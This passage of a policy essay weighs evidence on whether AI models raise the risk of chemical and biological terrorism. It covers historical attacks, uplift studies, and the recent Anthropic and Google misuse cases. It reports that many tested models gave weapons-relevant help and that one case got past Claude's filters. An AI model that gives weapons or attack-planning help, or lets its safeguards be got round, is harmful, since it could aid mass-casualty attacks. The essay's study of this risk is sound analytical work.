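The exercise cannot show that such an attack is likely, because RAND wrote the scenario and the participants had to accept it. People who have spent hours working through an imagined catastrophe will naturally ask for better preparation. RAND's public summary gives neither the number of participants nor a sponsor, so it is hard to judge how widely serving officials would share the participants' conclusions. The most useful finding is that the attacker was hard to identify. That finding does not depend on how likely the scenario is, because officials would have the same difficulty after an ordinary cyberattack.

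### The case against policy by nightmare

Arnold and Mauroni begin with weapons that people are using or developing now. Russia uses chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops, and China's armed forces are rethinking biological warfare, yet news coverage focuses on hypothetical AI-designed weapons.

They describe a cycle that has seriously harmed the United States. During the Cold War, technical advisers who understood unconventional weapons guided the debate. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, people from other fields took over with untested scenarios. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq and found no such weapons. Policymakers then lost interest in the subject, although Russia, Syria, North Korea and Iran continued to develop or use unconventional weapons. When Syria used chemical weapons, Washington had to improvise because its focus on an imaginary threat had displaced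 preparation for real ones.

The field is prone to this because specialists have few actual attacks to study and governments keep most of the relevant facts secret, so almost any scenario can sound reasonable. Arnold and Mauroni give the example of a surprise nuclear attack "from the blue", which the government once used to justify enormous stockpiles.

According to Arnold and Mauroni, the Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has stayed roughly flat for 20 years, whatever national strategies said about the danger. When officials add a new imagined weapon, they therefore spread the same budget over more threats, and soldiers end up with less protection from the agents that an enemy already has. Vague language encourages this because officials can, for example, spend defence funds on ordinary disease when "biothreat" covers natural outbreaks as well as deliberate attacks.

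The loss of specialist offices, including the CWMD Office, removes people who could have identified which step in a frightening scenario would fail. Several forums had already ended. US Strategic Command hosted yearly meetings from 2008 to 2017 where technical and policy staff agreed on priorities. The meetings declined after another command took over the subject, and they stopped after 2023.

Arnold and Mauroni write that concerns about AI "may be valid", but that a hypothetical threat should not displace existing ones until a proper threat assessment supports it with more than a proof of concept. They also want technology companies to learn how to approach national security questions, and suggest that Anthropic add specialists in biology or biological weapons to its council of former security officials.

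This is a sensible rule for dividing a fixed budget, but they give no test for when a possible attack becomes plausible. They rely most on evidence from real incidents, which could come too late for a very large and rare attack. They also assert that these threats have not become more complex or dangerous, but offer no evidence that AI has left them unchanged.

Arnold and Mauroni are closer to Hersman on institutions than their title suggests. She wants companies to have secret intelligence so that they can check theoretical risks against real data, and Arnold and Mauroni complain that secrecy stifles discussion with industry and universities. Her centre could produce the threat assessment they ask for. They think the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which she used to run, is the agency best suited to teach policymakers to question worst cases. But her centre, like the CWMD Office in 2024,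 would have a reason to find threats, so its analysts would need to be free to report that a scenario is unrealistic.

### Terrorists' attempts since the 1990s

The record of terrorism mostly supports Arnold and Mauroni. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had tens of thousands of followers, recruited trained scientists and could spend hundreds of millions of dollars. Its members made the nerve agent sarin and killed 13 people when they released it on the crowded Tokyo subway in March 1995.

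Al-Qaeda wanted such weapons too. When American forces entered Afghanistan in 2001, they found plans to produce mustard gas and nerve agents, laboratories for chemical and biological work, and videotapes of experiments (Harmouch, *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, 2026). The group also had contacts with Pakistani nuclear scientists. This is strong evidence of intent, but al-Qaeda's leaders never carried out an attack with such weapons.

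Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch set off a series of chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. According to the CIA officer who led operations against the bombers, the deaths came from the explosions rather than the chlorine. The Islamic State, which grew out of that branch, had about 30,000 fighters and at its height ruled more people than live in New York City. It produced mustard gas between 2015 and 2017, but only at low concentrations. There were also smaller ricin plots in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025, but none of the plotters managed to use the poison.

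The most skilled attacker belonged to no terrorist group. In October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a government scientist who worked on biological weapons and had access to secure laboratories. In 2016 a gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, nearly ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed.

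Terrorists who want to kill therefore have easier methods, and usually choose them. But the cases show that some groups wanted unconventional weapons badly enough to spend years and large sums on them. If a lack of expertise was the main thing that stopped them, AI could help such groups a good deal. AI advice would help less if the main obstacle was that the material is hard to produce and spread, or that guns and bombs work better.

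### Tests and cases since 2024

In a RAND study published in January 2024, teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts judged how workable the plans were and found no significant difference between the two groups. The models it tested are now several generations old. In December 2025, RAND found that models can guide users in this kind of work. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) compares the two results but points out that RAND used different methods and measures. The difference between the results therefore does not show how much the models improved, though the later result is the better guide to current models.

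The British AI Security Institute also reported in December 2025 that frontier models had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions, according to EconoTimes. The models still struggled to complete the whole design of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. That task is closer to what an attacker would need to do than answering separate questions is. The institute warned that results from controlled tests might not carry over to real work.

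Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit, put questions about weapons of mass destruction to 27 AI models in a study published in July 2026. It found that 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available and a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack. The results reflect poorly on the models' safeguards, but they do not show that someone who followed the advice would have succeeded.

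In a September 2026 report on misuse of Claude, Anthropic flagged five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people used the model for biological work that might have applications in weapons. The company did not claim that these users meant harm or that an attack was near. To judge intent, it combined technical facts, such as whether the work involved a germ that could cause a pandemic, with facts about the users, such as their institution, their country and whether they had hidden their identity or location.

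In one of the cases, the company's filters did not block Claude from giving the user information, because the research could serve legitimate purposes and was explicitly about making a germ weaker. Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy, says in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* that using such a tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. Google reported a single case that seems more clearly malicious, in which a user tried to produce a guide to developing a biological weapon.

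These are the first documented cases from Anthropic, and they are more useful than another test score because they involve real users. But it is hard to tell from five cases in nine months how common the problem is, because careful attackers may have escaped notice and some of the five may be honest scientists. Anthropic was also judging cases involving its own product. The secret intelligence that Hersman wants to share could help, since a government might know whether an institution has links to a weapons programme.

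On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. He said the outcome he feared had not yet happened. His concern deserves some weight because he has access to intelligence that other commentators do not, but he gave no case that the public could use to check it.

The clearest evidence of terrorists using AI concerns ordinary weapons rather than weapons of mass destruction. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who described using AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Members of the Islamic State had come to train them in person. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) describes AI as part of the group's combat and daily operations.

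| Evidence | Knowledge | Intent | Ability to carry out an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's test of 2024 | Models gave no significant help | Not tested | Plans only |
| RAND's finding of December 2025 | Models can guide users | Not tested | No attack shown |
| British AI Security Institute | Models beat the expert benchmark | Not tested | Models struggled with a complete design |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Many models gave useful answers | Not tested | Not tested |
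| Anthropic's five cases | Users sought relevant help | Possible | None shown |
| Google's case | A user sought a guide | Apparent | None shown |
| MI5's warning | No public evidence | No public evidence | Feared outcome has not happened |
| Boko Haram interviews | Members learned to use AI | Clear | Ordinary weapons only |

The last row fits the forecast in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses. It also supports an argument in Breaking Defense (2026) that AI companies should take conventional attacks as seriously as CBRN threats and hire people who understand terrorism. Hersman's centre would put CBRN threats first. That is reasonable for a body whose main advantage is access to secrets, but AI companies would then need another way to learn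 about the attacks terrorists are actually planning with their products.

### How far practical skill still protects

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis (2026) argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker's own side. He thinks AI can help people design more sophisticated ones but does not change how hard they are to use or the reasons not to use them.

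Lewis is right that design is only one part of an attack, but he counts only two uses of biological weapons, in a salad bar and a subway car, and omits the anthrax letters. The reasons for restraint also depend on the attacker. A government has to fear retaliation and the infection of its own people, but a cult that expects the end of the world may not care about either.

He also places the difficulty at a later stage than Callahan, who saw making the substance as the main barrier. If he is right, AI help in the laboratory would add less to the danger than she feared. Aum Shinrikyo's experience fits both views, because its members had trouble with both production and delivery.

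People learn laboratory work largely by failing and finding out why, and AI might weaken the barrier most by helping with this. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports a warning from the Center for a New American Security that models able to troubleshoot failed experiments could help groups acquire biological agents faster. Aum's scientists had to find their own mistakes, but a group today could describe a problem to a model trained on most of the published literature. The model would still need an accurate description of what went wrong on the bench.

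None of the results in the table measures that kind of help in a real laboratory. A fair test would be an uplift study in which beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task with similar steps, some with the model and some without. If those with the model did much better, that would support Hersman's position. If most people in both groups failed, Arnold and Mauroni could argue more confidently that good answers to written questions have not made attacks much easier.

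### How to weigh a disaster that has not happened

Both sides appeal to the attacks of September 2001, which congressional investigators blamed partly on a "failure of imagination". Brookings (2020) explains that people facing this kind of uncertainty often switch to "possibilistic" thinking, which means inventing unexpected scenarios and concentrating on their impact, not their probability. This is a natural response when nobody can calculate the probabilities, but Arnold and Mauroni want policymakers to give up the habit.

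In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, Lawson (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the same event. He argues that stories of technological doom helped distract the United States from al-Qaeda in the late 1990s, and that officials are now repeating the mistake with AI. The two accounts are compatible, because the government may have imagined other threats in great detail while hardly considering the one that mattered, and nobody could be sure at the time which one that was.

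Past attacks give less guidance than they seem to. In the 25 years after September 2001, no terrorist group killed hundreds of people with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Suppose the chance of such an attack had been 11 per cent every year. The chance of getting through all 25 years without one would have been:

0.89²⁵ ≈ 5 per cent

Twenty-five years without such an event are therefore good evidence against a yearly chance much above one in ten, but weak evidence against a chance of one in a hundred. Nearly all of those years also came before attackers had capable AI models. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

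The size of the possible harm cannot settle the dispute, because the expected loss also depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose an attack would kill a million people. If the annual chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, far more than terrorists kill in the United States in an ordinary year. If the chance is one in 10 million, the expected loss is one life every ten years. An official could justify a large programme with the first estimate but almost nothing with the second, and existing evidence cannot show which is closer to the truth.

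*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* judges it "likely or probable" that more wars outside great-power rivalry would increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, mainly because AI capabilities would spread and help attackers plan. It expresses more confidence in a rise in attackers' success rate than in a rise in the number of attempts or the damage done, and it is least certain about biology. Separating these three effects is useful because people who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about how many terrorists would want to use it for an attack.

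Insurance offers a more practical method. For years the US government has required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. *Dark Speculation* proposes that analysts systematically generate and refine catastrophe scenarios and combine them with quantitative analysis. This answers part of Arnold and Mauroni's complaint, because officials would have to weigh a priced scenario against chloropicrin when deciding what to fund. The prices would be guesses at first, but specialists would have to state their assumptions, and others could then dispute a particular number instead of how frightening a story is.

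### Whether warnings give attackers ideas

Public warnings can give terrorists ideas. In a 1999 memo, which a journalist later found on a computer from Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. This is one man's account, and al-Qaeda might have discovered the idea anyway, but it shows that terrorists listen to what their enemies say they fear.

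Paxton worries about how China will interpret talk that AI could end humanity from Americans who also want to keep China from sharing its benefits. Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States intends to use AI against them, perhaps even for biological weapons, and prepare accordingly. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look threatening to another. Paxton presents this as a possibility and gives no evidence that China has reacted this way.

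On Lewis's argument, the danger appears limited, because a warning does not remove the practical reasons against using a biological weapon. But using one can do harm even if it fails as a weapon of mass destruction. The anthrax letters killed five people and helped to convince the Bush administration that terrorists were now using such weapons.

Hersman's centre would reduce the problem by circulating detailed warnings among people with clearances instead of publishing them. But secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to correct mistakes. American leaders went to war in Iraq partly because of intelligence about Iraqi weapons that turned out to be false, and outsiders had little chance to challenge it beforehand. A reasonable compromise would be to keep methods and suspects secret but publish the general judgement, the analysts' confidence in it and any later correction. Officials could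 then warn the public without revealing which attack they consider easiest.

### What the Belfer Center's predictions could settle

On 15 October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Juelich and others. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to the causes. The paper applies this method to a terrorist attack by cyber, biological or chemical means, and studies how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to it. It describes two hypothetical scenarios and makes nine predictions about how the first major attack may happen. A Harvard Gazette article, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), presents the work as a warning that companies must act now.

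Events could prove these predictions wrong, which makes them an improvement on a scenario that can be adjusted after the fact. They also partly meet Arnold and Mauroni's demand that assumptions be tested. An investigation after an attack could establish whether the attacker was a beginner or a trained scientist, which model he used, whether he had to get past its safeguards, and whether he could have found the same help elsewhere. We could learn a great deal from those facts about whether practical skill had still been a barrier.

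However, predictions about how an attack will happen can be checked only after one happens, so they cannot show beforehand that an attack is likely. If years pass without an attack, Arnold and Mauroni can say that the threat was never plausible, while Hersman can say that the precautions worked or that the danger is still to come.

Failed attempts would provide evidence sooner, because they are more common than successful ones. If AI is lowering the barrier, investigators should begin to find plotters with less training getting further than the ricin makers did. If plotters keep giving up at the same stage as before, AI is probably not lowering it. A University of Maryland database of attempts by violent groups to acquire or use CBRN weapons could show such a change, but the US government stopped funding it in 2024. Arnold and Mauroni write that the team still collects the data but can no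 longer afford to maintain the database, and suggest that AI companies pay for it.
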